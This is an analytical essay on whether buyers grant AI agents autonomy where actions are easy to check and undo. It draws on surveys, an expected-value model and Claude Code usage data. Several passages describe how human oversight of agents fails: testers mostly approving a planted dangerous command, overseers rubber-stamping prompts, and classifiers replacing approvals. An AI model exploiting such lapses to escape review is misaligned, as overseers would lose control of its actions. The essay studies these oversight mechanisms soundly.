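# Verifiability and reversibility as predictors of where buyers accept AI autonomy

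## AI agents, autonomy, and what it means to check and undo an action

An AI agent is an AI system that can use tools to take actions, such as running code, sending messages or paying for things. People and organisations let agents do some kinds of work with almost no supervision but watch others closely. For example, if an agent changes a few lines of a program and an automatic test fails, the programmer can go back to the earlier version. If an agent buys a non-refundable plane ticket for the wrong day, the traveller sees the mistake at once but cannot get the money back.

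One explanation that builds on this difference is that buyers let an agent act alone to the extent that they can easily tell whether its work is right and easily undo it when it is wrong. Elsewhere, they keep a person in charge. Stated this loosely, the claim could fit almost any outcome, because buyers can find some way to check almost any work and make up for almost any loss. Its terms need precise definitions before any case can count for or against it.

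### Agents, autonomy and acceptance

The definition of an agent above follows Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a study of how people use the company's Claude models. It is broad enough to include both coding agents that edit files and computer-use agents, which operate websites or programs by clicking and typing as a person would. It excludes chatbots that only answer questions.

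Autonomy is how much an agent does without a person approving or directing each step. Anthropic treats it as a feature of a deployment, which depends on the model's behaviour, how the user supervises it and the product's design. The company's coding agent, Claude Code, requires approval for each action by default, but users can give the same model more autonomy by switching that requirement off. A more capable model therefore does not have more autonomy unless a buyer grants it. The buyer is the person, company or public body that decides to use the agent and sets its permissions. Buyers are not always the people harmed by an agent's mistakes. For example, a hospital may choose an agent whose errors harm patients.

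Acceptance here means what buyers let an agent do alone in practice, which surveys don't measure directly. *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues, 2026) asked 289 American adults with experience of AI to judge nine scenarios each, from a pool of 45, but they did not delegate any real tasks. Many respondents favoured "bounded autonomy", in which the AI does much of the task and a person keeps oversight or the final say. They were more willing to delegate travel and communication than health matters. This seems to conflict with the claim that buyers accept more autonomy where actions are reversible, since bookings and messages are among the harder things to undo. However, the average for a whole domain may combine booking with harmless planning.

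Dizon, Sta. Maria and colleagues (2026), in *Delegating or Doing?*, watched 73 students carry out sixteen tasks in a web application for managing posts and user accounts. Fifty of the students had an AI assistant that could do the work for them. The researchers found no significant link between the type of operation and the choice to delegate. This is evidence against the claim that people keep irreversible actions, such as deletions, for themselves, but it is weak evidence because the records existed for the experiment and a wrong deletion presumably did the students no harm. Differences between individuals accounted for about half the variation in use of the assistant. That finding is harder to dismiss, and it suggests that two buyers may grant quite different autonomy for the same action.

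### Checking and undoing

Software is the standard example of work that is easy to check and undo, thanks to three ordinary practices: testing, version control and sandboxing. A test is a small program that runs a piece of code on a known input and compares the result with the right answer. A large project may have thousands of tests, which run automatically. A version control system, usually Git, keeps saved states of a project. Colorado State University's student guide *Going back to an earlier version* describes it as the undo button students get once their work is in Git. A sandbox is an isolated computing environment where code can run and fail without affecting anything outside.

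For exact definitions the best starting point is Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *Intelligent AI Delegation*, a Google DeepMind paper on how people and AI systems should hand tasks to one another. It lists eleven characteristics of a task. Verifiability is the relative difficulty and cost of validating the outcome, high for computer code or mathematical proofs and low for open-ended research. Reversibility is the degree to which someone can undo the task's effects. Seen from the buyer's side, both need a little more detail:

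- Verifiability is how cheaply, quickly and reliably the buyer can tell whether the agent's work is right.
- Reversibility is how fully, quickly and cheaply the buyer can undo the effects of an action.

Speed, effort and reliability need to be judged separately, because a check can do well on one and badly on another. A lawyer can reliably check an agent's summary of a contract only by reading the contract, which is the work the agent was supposed to save. Running tests is quick and takes little effort, but it reliably catches only the faults that somebody thought to test for.

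The timing of a check matters as much as the effort it takes. An advance check inspects a proposed action before it takes effect, as when a shopper looks over an order and presses "confirm". An after-the-fact check inspects the result. The plane ticket is easy to verify, since anyone can read the date on it, but reading the date after the purchase is nearly useless. After-the-fact checks are useful mainly when the buyer can still undo the action and the error shows up in time. Tomašev and colleagues point out that some errors surface only long after a task counts as complete. A sandbox is valuable partly because tests can run after the agent has changed the code but before any customer uses it, which makes them an advance check on the release.

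Advance checks require a person's attention every time. Tomašev and colleagues warn that overseers who receive too many requests may approve them by habit. An approval prompt also reduces autonomy by definition. A buyer who inspects every purchase beforehand lets the agent fill a shopping basket but does not yet let it buy on its own.

Compensation gives the injured party money or a replacement without reversing the act, as with refunds, disputed card charges, insurance and legal liability. Tomašev and colleagues propose a form of compensation for long chains of agents, in which an agent either accepts full liability for everything further down the chain, in effect insuring the user, or stops and asks for new authority. If a sub-agent emails a private file to a stranger, the user of such a chain is paid, but the stranger still has the file.

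Stakes are also a separate matter. Tomašev and colleagues call them criticality, meaning how severe the consequences of failure are. A trivial reminder sent to a friend is irreversible but hardly matters, while a faulty change to a bank's software can matter enormously and still be reversible for the first few minutes. *Assistant or Actor?* (Pochampally, An and Chen, 2026) came close to separating the effects of stakes and reversibility. Twenty computer science students used OpenClaw, a general-purpose agent, for five tasks and rated each from 1 to 5 on how much they trusted the agent and how much they wanted it to ask first. When the agent emailed a professor, a task of moderate stakes, trust averaged 3.10 and the wish for approval 4.65. When it picked out the final version of a graded assignment, the task with the highest stakes, trust averaged 3.80 and the wish for approval only 2.40.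 The students could check the chosen file before handing it in but could not unsend the email. The email also reached another person, however, and Pochampally and colleagues acknowledge that their design cannot show which difference explains the ratings. High stakes alone were evidently not enough to make the students want control, but the study doesn't establish whether irreversibility alone would have been.

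When buyers can't check individual actions or undo them, track records and loss caps can still offer some protection. A track record is an error rate measured over many past cases, like the one an insurer keeps on drivers, so it doesn't show whether a particular action is right. It can also mislead, because an agent that takes only easy tasks will have a low error rate. A loss cap, such as a spending ceiling or restricted permissions, limits how much harm an agent can do but doesn't undo its actions.

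### Four test cases

Tomašev and colleagues give sending an email as an example of an irreversible action and drafting one as an example of a reversible action. The draft and the sent email may have identical words and be equally easy to check, but once the email is sent, even a prompt correction only adds a second email without removing the first. Checking an email before it is sent is therefore far more useful than checking it afterward. One student in the OpenClaw study had told the agent to send the message once it was written, but still thought a person should have reviewed it first.

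Whether an action can be reversed depends partly on the circumstances in which it is taken. *Intelligent AI Delegation* lists deleting a database as an irreversible action, but a company that backed up the database an hour earlier loses only the last hour's entries. Buyers can therefore purchase more reversibility, but they can also overestimate how much they have. Claude Code has a rewind function for restoring files, but according to Anthropic's documentation it covers only edits that the agent makes directly. If the agent deletes a file by running a system command, rewind does not restore it. A buyer who does not know this may grant the agent autonomy in the mistaken belief that rewind can undo such deletions. Acceptance presumably depends on how reversible buyers believe actions are, so reversibility could predict acceptance even where the outcome is bad.

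Suppose an agent writes a password into code that anyone on the internet can read. Git can undo the change, but it records the reversal as a new entry, as the guide Git Magic explains in *Basic Tricks*. The earlier entry stays in the history, including the password. Wiping the history would not help if someone had already copied it. The owner can stop further harm by changing the password, so the damage may be small, but a leaked medical record can't be fixed this way. Leaking information is about as irreversible as anything an agent can do without touching the physical world, which is easy to miss because the file itself is easy to restore.

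By the definition above, a refund compensates for a purchase but doesn't undo it. This distinction matters little in practice to a buyer who has lost only money, provided the refund is full, quick and certain. It matters more when the purchase has had other effects. For example, the traveller with the wrong ticket may get the fare back but find that the right flight has sold out. Anyone testing the claim should therefore check what each refund leaves unrepaired, and not count every refundable purchase as reversible.

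### A prediction and a piece of advice

The claim is about what buyers actually do, while much of the writing on checking and undoing actions is about what they should do. The two are easy to confuse because they use the same terms.

Anthropic cautiously makes the verifiability half of the prediction. Software is comparatively easy to test and review, which makes it easier to trust an agent and catch its mistakes. In law, medicine or finance, checking the output may take significant effort, which could slow the growth of trust. This doesn't rule out trust developing later in some other way.

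In *Specifying the Delegated-Autonomy Boundary*, Arora, Vogelsang and Sharma (2026) offer a checklist for requirements engineers, who define what a system must do before it is built. The checklist rules out an agent where nobody can verify the outcomes, or where the actions are irreversible or high-stakes. For agents that pass, they sort actions into those the agent may carry out alone, those it may only propose, and those it may never take.

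Arora and colleagues' two worked examples show how much such advice can differ from a forecast. They approve an agent that coordinates the discharge of hospital patients, which may read charts and draft instructions, but a clinician has to sign. They reject an agent that reviews computer code because a simpler system would do the job, even though the agent's mistakes are easy to spot and reverse. A market that followed their checklist would not necessarily put coding agents first.

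Evidence for the advice to give AI agents autonomy where their actions can be checked and undone is not evidence for the prediction that buyers will do so. Buyers in a hurry may let an agent make changes that nobody can undo, which would contradict the prediction but not the advice. A buyer may also keep a person in charge of work that is easy to check because the law requires it, in which case the law would explain the decision better than verifiability does.

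### From tools to agents

The question matters because of an older argument about whether AI systems would act at all. In 2012 Holden Karnofsky, then co-executive director of the charity evaluator GiveWell, complained in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* that the institute, which was concerned with the dangers of AI, neglected the difference between a tool and an agent. Both work out which action would best serve some goal. A tool then presents the answer for a person to use or ignore, as Google Maps presents a route, while an agent carries out the action. Karnofsky thought tools were far safer and expected even very advanced AI to work as a tool, since nearly all software already could.

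The essayist Gwern Branwen, in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, replied that tool AIs would lose out to agents in competition. The economic argument rests on Amdahl's law, a rule from computing that limits how much a process gains from speeding up one part. If human review takes up a share *h* of the total time, making everything else instantaneous speeds up the process by a factor of at most 1/*h*. If review takes half the time, the process can at most double in speed. As the AI's work takes less time, review takes up a larger share, and removing the reviewer brings a larger speedup. The reviewer may also stop being useful. In chess played by teams of humans and computers, the humans at first improved the machine's choices, but from about 2007 they increasingly lost games through their own mistakes. Branwen adds that agents learn better because they can choose what data to gather.

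In a comment under Karnofsky's post, a system administrator described writing programs that answer a question and, once they did so reliably, letting them act with as little human input as possible. Karnofsky had allowed for something similar on a small scale, with people skipping particular review steps once those had proved sound. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, a more recent page from the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gives a commercial reason for the same shift from answering to acting: AI companies build agents because it makes business sense and their users want them.

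Branwen concedes that regulation and the fear of rare disasters may slow or stop adoption in places, "but the pressure will always be there". If acceptance depends on checking and undoing, the pressure is also predictably uneven. Removing the reviewer saves time in any line of work, but it lets through the errors the reviewer would have caught. In software, tests catch many of those errors anyway, and version control undoes them. With the non-refundable ticket, the reviewer was the only protection. On this view, tools should become agents quickly in some trades and remain tools for a long time in others.

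Branwen's own leading example, high-frequency trading, is hard to reconcile with that view. *Intelligent AI Delegation* names financial trades as actions with irreversible effects, yet firms let software trade faster than any person could follow. They still removed the human reviewer because the business would have been impossible with one.

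## How a buyer decides whether to let an agent act alone

As high-frequency trading shows, buyers consider the value of the work and the agent's error rate as well as whether the work can be checked and undone. A short formula can combine all four factors. It assumes a buyer who cares only about average gains and losses. No real buyer is quite like that, but the formula shows which changes in a task should change the buyer's decision.

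### The value of acting alone

Suppose an agent carries out a task by itself and the buyer checks the result afterward. On average the buyer gains

*B* − *c* − *p*[*d r* + (1 − *d*)*L*]

- *B* is the benefit of having the task done, such as the working time it saves.
- *c* is the cost of checking the result.
- *p* is the chance that the agent makes an error.
- *d* is the chance that the check catches an error, if there is one.
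- *r* is the cost of undoing an error the buyer has caught.
- *L* is the loss if the error stands.

The part in square brackets is the average cost of an error. The buyer finds and undoes a share *d* of errors, which then cost only *r* each, and the rest cost the full *L*. A buyer who never checked would lose *pL* on average, so checking and undoing errors saves *p d* (*L* − *r*) and costs *c*.

That saving is a product, so it is zero if either part is zero. With the non-refundable ticket, *r* is as large as *L*, so spotting the wrong date saves nothing. An unwanted subscription would cost almost nothing to undo if the seller is willing to refund it. But if the charge appears on a card statement that the buyer never reads, *d* is zero. The claim that buyers grant autonomy where they can check and undo therefore requires both properties, since either is worth little without the other.

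*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a paper on using AI models to write, defend and test software, ranks reversibility as the most important criterion for automating an action because it "converts an error into a cost". In the formula, this reduces *L* to *r*. But an error can be reversed only if someone finds it, so it is hard to see why reversibility should rank above verifiability. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) is closer to the formula, with a theorem that reviewing an agent's actions and being able to undo harm cannot replace prevention when the harm is irreversible. When *r* equals *L*, the buyer can still use a more accurate agent, cap the loss or step in before the agent acts.

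Stepping in beforehand usually means approving each action. If a task takes *n* actions, each approval costs *a*, and approvals catch a share *e* of the errors, the buyer gains on average

*B* − *n a* − *p*(1 − *e*)*L*

This assumes that rejecting a bad proposal costs nothing extra and that any error the approver misses will stand. Acting alone is the better choice when

*n a* − *c* > *p*[*d r* + (*e* − *d*)*L*]

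The left side is the attention the buyer saves by skipping approval, minus the attention the later check takes. The right side is the extra loss from errors. If later checks catch as large a share of errors as approvals would, the right side shrinks to *p d r*, which is tiny when errors are easy to undo.

### Code and plane tickets

The numbers in this table are invented. They could be in dollars, and only their relative sizes matter.

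| Task | *B* | *c* | *p* | *d* | *r* | *L* | Approvals | Agent alone | With approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding task | 50 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.95 | 2 | 500 | 40 at 0.5 each | 46 | 25 |
| Non-refundable ticket | 15 | 1 | 0.1 | any | 400 | 400 | 1 at 1 | −26 | 10 |
| Refundable ticket | 15 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.95 | 10 | 400 | 1 at 1 | 11 | 10 |
| Refundable ticket, errors rarely noticed | 15 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 10 | 400 | 1 at 1 | −18 | 10 |
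| Non-refundable ticket, more accurate agent | 15 | 1 | 0.01 | any | 400 | 400 | 1 at 1 | 10 | 13.6 |

Approvals catch 90% of errors in every row. The buyer does best to let the coding agent work alone and to approve the first ticket agent's ticket, although the two agents err equally often and an uncorrected coding error does more damage than a wrong ticket. A refund policy makes it worthwhile to let the ticket agent act alone, but only if the traveller notices the mistakes. If the traveller catches only one in five, the policy is nearly useless and letting the agent act alone loses money again.

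The coding result depends heavily on the number of approvals. Acting alone is worth about 21 more than approving everything, and saved attention accounts for 19 of that. If one approval at 0.5 could cover the whole coding task, approval would be worth 44.5, almost as much as autonomy. Autonomy is therefore more attractive for long tasks made of many small steps, for a reason separate from checking and undoing. But the buyer can drop the approvals only because something else catches the errors. A buyer could also approve every step and run the tests afterward. For the coding task, this combination is worth about 29, still far below the 46 for acting alone. For the refundable ticket, it is worth about 13, slightly more than acting alone, so a cautious traveller might keep the approval even there.

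In the last row, the agent makes a tenth as many errors, and letting it buy the non-refundable ticket without approval becomes worthwhile, so accuracy can make up for irreversibility. But approval still gives the better result, because one tap counts as 1 and prevents an average loss of 3.6. Even if the traveller skips the pointless later check, approval remains worthwhile until the agent errs less than about once in 360 purchases. For expensive purchases that nobody can undo, a single confirmation should remain in use long after the agent has become accurate.

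### How many errors approvals catch

The assumption that approvals catch 90% of errors is generous. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment on 1,053 paid testers, who used the company's coding agent in an environment built for the study. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after fifty or more prompts. With *e* at 0.136, the forty approvals in the coding example are worth −13, so the buyer would be better off not using the agent.

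Anthropic ran the study while preparing to stop asking users for those approvals. The testers were also not protecting their own work, and people may look harder when a mistake would destroy something they care about. Outside the experiment, Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, but most of those commands are presumably safe, so the figure doesn't show how many errors users miss. Users reject 39% of the whole plans that the agent presents for approval. Some rejections will reflect taste, but users clearly do read some of what they are asked to approve. The share of errors that approvals catch probably falls as the number of prompts rises, which makes forty approvals less worthwhile than the table shows and a single approval of a ticket fairly worthwhile.

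In the same experiment, an automatic classifier that inspects each command before it runs blocked 89% of the dangerous commands. In the coding example, such a check is worth about 44.5 if it costs almost nothing to run, and it takes none of the buyer's attention. Advance checks do not always reduce autonomy, because software can sometimes do them.

Acceptance is also harder to measure when approval is a formality, because a bank that requires a signature on every action may in practice have accepted an autonomous agent. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) points out that in such cases the agent's real autonomy is higher than the company's policy states. It recommends measuring how long reviewers take, how often they edit or reject a proposal, and whether they notice planted errors.

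Buyers can also review some actions and let others through. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) models this choice, assuming that unreviewed errors spread into later work. In its example, when the expected harm from an unreviewed action is about a third of the cost of reviewing one, the best policy is to let the agent take 78% of its actions without review. That share falls to 8% when the harm rises to 0.8 of the review cost, and to zero when the harm exceeds the review cost. The paper describes the model as conceptual, and the exact numbers depend on how fast errors spread. If errors didn't spread, the best policy would be to review either everything or nothing.

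Sometimes there isn't time for approval. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* compares the time left for a decision with the time a competent person needs to review it. If the review would take too long, the buyer can only let the system act alone or not automate the task. For a trading firm in that position, letting the system act alone only has to be worth more than zero, while for the traveller it has to be worth more than requiring approval.

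### The value of waiting

Economists studied irreversible choices long before anyone could buy an AI agent. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, and the economist Claude Henry in the same year, considered, for example, whether to build on wild land. Development is permanent, so waiting keeps a choice open that building would remove. If people will know more about the land's value next year, comparing today's average benefits undervalues leaving it alone for now. Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck made a similar argument about business investment in *Investment Under Uncertainty* (1994), where a firm that builds a factory gives up the chance to see where prices go first.

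Suppose acting will turn out to be worth *X* and holding back *Y*, and the decision-maker will learn both by waiting. Leaving aside any cost of delay, the value of waiting is

*E*[max(*X*, *Y*)] − max(*E*[*X*], *E*[*Y*])

where *E* means the average over the possible outcomes. The first term is the average result of choosing after learning, and the second is the result of choosing now on the basis of averages. The difference is never negative, because a person who waits can always make the choice they would have made earlier. It doesn't depend on a dislike of risk.

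In an invented example, a traveller can buy a ticket to a Tuesday meeting for 300 today or 340 tomorrow. There is a 30% chance that the meeting will move to Wednesday, and the traveller will know by tomorrow. Buying a non-refundable ticket today costs 402 on average, because in three cases out of ten the traveller needs a second ticket at 340. Waiting costs 340. If the airline refunds tickets for a fee of 10, buying today costs 315 on average, which is less than waiting. An agent that buys promptly therefore saves money when tickets are refundable but wastes it when they are not, even if it has its facts right.

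Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, showed that the environmental and business versions of option value are formally equivalent. Postponing a decision has value only if the decision-maker learns something in the meantime and can still change the decision. The formula for agents contains a product for the same reason, since catching an error is worth something only if the buyer can undo it. The same reasoning applies to an approval prompt, which is a short delay. It is useful if the person knows something the agent doesn't, such as that the meeting might move, but not if they click "approve" without looking.

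The argument also applies to the decision to start delegating. Pindyck described irreversible investment as "killing" an option, and found that under moderate uncertainty a firm should build much less capacity than it would if it could reverse the investment. A buyer can withdraw an agent's permissions at any time, but that doesn't undo what the agent has already done. If agents are improving and other people's experience will soon reveal their error rates, buyers have a reason to hold off on irreversible tasks even when the average gain already looks positive. For reversible tasks, a trial risks little and supplies the missing information. Buyers should therefore delegate reversible work early and wait longer to delegate irreversible work, though they need not refuse it forever.

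How much the value of waiting matters in practice is unclear. The OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter from a guide to cost-benefit analysis, cites a study of Costa Rican forests in which the value of waiting justified more conservation but affected the decision far less than questions about what the forests were worth. Delay can also do harm, as the chapter notes about climate policy. For agents too, the size of *L* may usually matter more than the value of waiting.

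### What the formula leaves out

The most serious omission is who bears the loss. *L* is the buyer's own loss, and the buyer has no direct reason to count anyone else's. Suppose a travel agency uses the ticket agent from the table, and its customers bear 360 of the 400 that a wrong non-refundable ticket costs. The agency's own *L* is then 40, and letting the agent act alone is worth 10 to it, the same as if the agency bore the full loss and the agent made a tenth as many mistakes. The customers lose an average of 36 per booking. Companies that use customer service agents are often in this position.

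*Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) presents a mathematical model of the same conflict between workers and their employers. A worker decides whether to hand a task to an AI and how carefully to check the result, and redoes the task after finding an error. In the main illustration, the AI succeeds 65% of the time and the worker 75%. Suppose doing the task takes the worker 2 units of effort, and the worker is too poor at spotting errors for checking to be worthwhile. With the paper's other illustrative values, the worker gains 0.6 by handing over the task unchecked, while the employer loses 2. This conflict arises even though nobody in the example is lazy or mistaken about the AI. Because a worker in the model gains most by delegating either everything or nothing, a slight improvement in the AI could change a worker's behaviour abruptly.

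Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, apply the argument to the whole economy. They agree that early adoption clustered where people could check the output in seconds, as with chat, images and short code. But they expect competition to push companies into using agents whose work is impractical to check, since the companies keep the gains while others bear much of the risk. If they are right, verifiability explains where adoption began but will poorly predict where it spreads next. They also warn that AI systems that check other AI systems may share their blind spots. A buyer who relies on such a check may overestimate *d*.

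The formula uses averages, so it treats a 1% chance of losing 100,000 the same as a certain loss of 1,000. These are not equivalent for a small company that the larger loss would bankrupt. The formula also treats *p* as fixed, although an attacker who can influence what the agent reads may raise it at will. Buyers rarely know *p* or *d*, so they act on guesses.

People sometimes keep a task for reasons unrelated to errors. In the survey by Wheeler and colleagues, people who worried about losing personal fulfilment wanted less automation, while those who expected to save money wanted more. Someone who enjoys planning holidays may refuse even a flawless travel agent, which the formula can represent only with a small or negative *B*.

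### Rival explanations

Software is easy to check and undo, but it differs from other work in several more ways that could also explain the early success of coding agents. The competing explanations lead to different predictions for other kinds of work.

One rival starts with training. Reinforcement learning is a method in which an AI system attempts a task many times and learns from a score for each attempt, so it works best where a computer can do the scoring. The AI researcher Jason Wei, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, proposed that the ease of training an AI to do a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is. He lists five criteria:

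1. People agree on what a good solution is.
2. Checking a solution takes seconds.
3. Many checks can run at the same time.
4. The result of the check closely tracks the real quality of the solution.
5. The check can rank solutions by how good they are, beyond a simple pass or fail.

Andrej Karpathy argues in *Verifiability* that the environment an AI practises in has to be resettable, so the AI can start again; efficient, so it can make many attempts; and rewardable, so an automatic process can score them. He expects AI to progress quickly on verifiable tasks such as mathematics and code, and more slowly on creative or strategic ones.

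This closely resembles the claim about buyers, but Wei and Karpathy are writing about what an AI company can check and reset during training. A company could build a mock airline website, let an agent book ten thousand tickets, score every booking and reset the site. That would make the agent more accurate, which lowers *p*, but it wouldn't let a traveller cancel a real ticket. If the buyer's ability to check and undo also matters, travellers should let an accurate agent buy refundable tickets before non-refundable ones, whereas if training is the whole explanation, they should treat the two alike. Advertising copy tests the opposite case, because a computer can't easily score it but a buyer can read a draft and throw it away.

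The effect of training may also fade. In Dwarkesh Patel's podcast interview *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, the head of Anthropic said that skills learned on verifiable tasks already carry over substantially to others. If this continues, agents will become good at work their buyers still can't check, and the two explanations will be easier to tell apart.

The best available comparison across occupations seems at first to favour training. *Who Delegates to AI?* (Lee, Cheon and Kim, 2026) analysed about 888,000 skill files shared on GitHub, which are written instructions that set up an agent for a particular job. It measured how closely the files resembled the tasks of 748 occupations. This resemblance had a rank correlation of 0.56 with an index of how well each occupation's tasks suit reinforcement learning, but only 0.26 with actual use of Claude.

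However, in the study behind that index, *What Jobs Can AI Learn?* (2026), 43.9% of tasks score zero because they fail a test of physical feasibility. Roofers and oral surgeons are also near the bottom of Lee and colleagues' ranking. Part of the correlation may therefore reflect only that software agents can't do physical work. The files come mostly from technically skilled early adopters. They are better evidence about delegation than about autonomy, because they show what people ask agents to do but not how closely anyone supervises the agents.

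Another explanation is that developers built agents for people like themselves. Amodei said on the podcast Cheeky Pint that the biggest cause of the growth in coding was that programmers are close to the people who develop AI and adopt new tools quickly. On this view, other trades are behind and will catch up as they become familiar with agents, whether or not their work is reversible. Amodei also told Patel that large companies adopt Claude Code months later than individual developers and start-ups because of legal, security and compliance reviews. That gives this view some support, since the code is about as easy to test in both places. Fortune (2026) reported that people with no programming background were using Claude Code to book theatre tickets and file taxes, so a tool built for coders can spread to tasks that are harder to undo. Those anecdotes don't show whether the users approved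 each step.

*Assistance to Autonomy* (Alvanakis Apostolou, Bosch and Holmström Olsson, 2026) reviewed 92 studies of agents in software development. The agents were most mature in later stages such as testing and deployment, where running the software shows whether it works. Work on the earlier stages consisted almost entirely of academic prototypes. Familiarity with AI should vary less within one industry than between industries, so it doesn't explain this difference alone. But only 13 of the 92 studies took place in industry, and a count of research papers is an indirect measure of what buyers accept. Feedback from running code also lets agents correct their own mistakes, so the review can't separate the effect of the buyer's ability to check the work from that of the agent's competence.

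Programmers are also expensive, which makes *B* large. If labour costs drive acceptance, agents should spread first in well-paid occupations, including those whose work is hard to check. Lee and colleagues found that their measure rises with wages in occupations that require a bachelor's degree or less, but falls with wages in those that require a master's degree or more. High pay therefore isn't enough to drive acceptance, though they can't tell whether the most educated workers have tasks that are hard to specify in advance or are choosing not to automate them.

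Patel suggested to Amodei that AI advanced quickly at coding because a codebase already contains much of the knowledge that a new employee would need months to pick up. If he is right, AI would also advance quickly in any other work with complete written records, even if mistakes were permanent.

Agents that shop or fill in forms face obstacles that coding agents mostly avoid. Some websites block automated visitors, which makes an agent useless there even if purchases are refundable. Reliability was also a problem. Amodei told Patel in early 2026 that scores on OSWorld, a test of operating a computer, had risen from about 15% to 65–70% in 15 months, but that computer use was still holding back deployment. If access and reliability are the real obstacles, acceptance should jump once websites allow agents and the agents work well, even if buyers can undo no more than before.

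Price and distribution could have a similar effect. A cheap agent inside an app people already use may spread faster than a better one they have to find and pay for. Default settings also matter. Since August 2026, Anthropic has started new Claude Code sessions on several plans in auto mode, which replaces most approval prompts with the automatic classifier. If autonomy rises after that, part of the rise will come from people who never changed the setting.

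## Coding agents, where autonomy spread first

Programmers' tools keep unusually good records of who or what wrote each change, whether anyone reviewed it and whether anyone later undid it, so researchers don't have to rely on surveys to study what buyers let coding agents do. Coding is also a useful case because most edits are easy to check and undo, but the same agent may be able to delete a company's live data.

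### From an instruction to a merged change

Suppose customers of an online shop can use the same discount code twice on one order, and a programmer asks an agent to fix this. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) describes the usual route for such a fix. Someone describes the problem in an issue, an entry in the project's task list. The agent works on a branch, a separate line of development that leaves the main version unchanged, and saves its work as commits, which are reversible changes. It then opens a pull request, a request for other people to review the changes. If they approve, someone merges the branch into the main version, and a later release delivers the fix to customers.

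| Stage | What can reveal an error | How to undo it |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction | The agent asks a question, or the programmer reads its plan | Correct the instruction |
| Edits on a branch | Tests run in a sandbox | Return to an earlier commit or delete the branch |
| Pull request | A colleague or an AI reviewer reads the changes | Close the request without merging |
| Merged change | Tests run again on the combined code | Add a commit that reverses the change |
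| Release | Error monitoring or customers' complaints | Restore the previous version and repair any damage separately |

Suppose the agent misreads the issue and stops customers from combining any two discount codes, even ones the shop allows together. The tests will miss this mistake unless one of them covers permitted combinations. A colleague who knows the shop's rules may notice it in the pull request. Until the release, undoing the mistake takes minutes and affects nobody outside the team. After the release, the team can still restore the old code quickly, but it owes refunds to customers who paid too much, and some customers will have gone elsewhere. In the earlier formula, *r*, the cost of undoing an error, stays small until the release and then jumps.

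A programmer can therefore let an agent work alone on a branch for hours, and a person can still decide whether to merge the result. Agents that work in the background without a developer's oversight cannot release software directly, as Eastwood points out in *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?*, an article from the MIT Sloan School of Management. This limit is roughly where we would expect it if autonomy is accepted for work that can be checked and undone, though the designers may have had other reasons for it.

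### How much autonomy programmers grant

The fullest measurements of autonomy in practice come from the February 2026 Anthropic study that supplied the definition of an agent. For part of the study, Claude labelled a random sample of 998,481 tool calls, which are single actions such as reading a file or sending a message. The calls came through Anthropic's public API, which other companies use to build Claude into their own products.

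Software engineering accounted for nearly 50% of the agents' calls, and no other field accounted for more than a few percent. About 80% of calls came from agents that seemed to have at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions or required approval. A human seemed to be involved in some way in 73% of calls. Only 0.8% of actions seemed irreversible, such as emailing a customer.

These figures fit the claim that buyers grant autonomy where they can check and undo the agent's work, but they support it less strongly than they appear to because they count calls rather than tasks. An agent that books flights might load forty web pages for every payment, so only about 2% of its calls would be irreversible even though every task ended in a purchase it couldn't undo. Counting calls also inflates coding's share, as Anthropic acknowledges, because a coding agent may edit and test the same files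 dozens of times in one task. Coding accounts for nearly half of all calls but could account for a much smaller share of tasks.

The labels are uncertain too. When Anthropic checked them by hand, Claude was nearly always right when it labeled work as having no human involvement, but it sometimes found human involvement where there was none. The 73% is therefore probably too high, although a customer's staff may also review work later, where Anthropic can't see it. Claude often couldn't tell whether an action was real or part of a test. The study also covers only one provider, and other providers' customers may use agents differently.

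Humans were involved in 87% of these calls on the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, but in 67% on complex ones, such as writing a compiler. Approvals take more time and effort as the number of steps grows, which explains this pattern better than caution about difficult work does. Caution should lead to more human involvement on complex tasks.

The rest of the study follows users of Claude Code, where Anthropic can observe whole sessions. Users with fewer than 50 sessions automatically approved every action in roughly 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, that share exceeded 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for users with around ten sessions. A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it stops.

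The two trends suggest that users gave up advance checks and instead watched the work and stepped in. This makes sense only if they can undo whatever the agent did before they noticed, so it is better evidence for the claim than the 0.8% figure is. The most common reason for interrupting, in 32% of cases, was to supply missing technical context or a correction, which sounds more like steering than preventing damage. Some of the change may also come from selection, since people who reach 750 sessions may have been readier to trust an agent from the beginning.

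Claude Code also paused on its own to ask for clarification, more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest ones. On complex tasks, it asked for clarification more often than people interrupted it. A user who switches off approvals may therefore still get some questions, though Anthropic cautions that the agent may not ask them at the right moments.

### Why the longest turns grew

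The median turn length stayed at about 45 seconds throughout the study, but the 99.9th percentile rose from under 25 minutes in October 2025 to over 45 minutes in January 2026.

Turns lengthened smoothly across model releases, including in the periods between them. If better models were the only cause, turns should have lengthened suddenly at each release and then leveled off until the next. Anthropic suggests that experienced users were building trust and attempting more ambitious tasks, and that the product itself was improving.

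This argument isn't conclusive, because people don't all change models on release day, and gradual switching would turn a sudden jump into a slope. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026), a study of one software company, reports that uptake of each new model there was spread over months. Demirer and colleagues found that the effects of AI tools on developers' output did track the timing of major model launches, though output is different from autonomy. Inside Anthropic, capability and autonomy rose together. Between August and December 2025, the success rate on employees' hardest tasks doubled while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3.

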